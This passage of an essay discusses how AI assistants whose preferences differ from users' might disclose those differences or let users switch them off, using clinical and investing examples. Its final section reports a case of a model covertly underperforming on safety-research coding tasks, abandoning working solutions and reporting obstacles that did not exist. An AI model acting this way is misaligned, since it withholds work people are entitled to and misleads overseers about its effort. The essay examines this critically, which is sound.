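A designer could also separate the assistant's estimate from its preferences. In the breast-cell example, the software could display a 15% risk of cancer and recommend a review, with a note that this recommendation treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that at four times as bad it would recommend leaving the sample alone. The clinician would then know exactly what the disagreement was about. This is much harder for an assistant that writes a political argument or searches through a thousand job applicants, because its preferences affect what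 it mentions and leaves out.

### Turning the difference off

If an assistant differs from its user only for the user's own good, the user should usually be able to turn the difference off. Otherwise the assistant overrules a preference it knows about, which even Buchak's argument for cautious defaults doesn't support. If the difference protects other people, letting the user turn it off could defeat its purpose. For example, a speed limit on a self-driving car won't do much to protect pedestrians if the owner can remove it.

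A switch could also help people understand the assistant. A clinician could compare the software's usual recommendation with the one it would make at their own cost ratio. If the two matched, the difference in preference wouldn't matter for that sample. If they differed, the clinician would know to think about how bad a miss would be instead of examining the cells again.

People may turn off an assistant's differing preferences exactly when they need them. An investor who asked for a calm assistant may want a different one on the day the market crashes. One solution could be to delay any change by a day, so that the investor could still overrule the assistant, but not in a moment of panic. None of the steering experiments gave people a switch like this, so it isn't clear how they would use one.

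### Disagreement the user can't see

Disclosure and switches are little use if the assistant acts on its disagreement by secretly doing worse work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, against 16% in matching tasks framed as capabilities research. According to excerpts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI found no evidence that this was strategic, and a simpler explanation is that the model had doubts about the tasks but didn't openly refuse them.

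Nobody had designed this difference, and instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, so telling an assistant to be cautious may not be enough to make it cautious. The model didn't state its doubts, and the researchers could easily have concluded that a good idea had failed. If they had known about the doubts, they could have answered them, changed the task or used another model.
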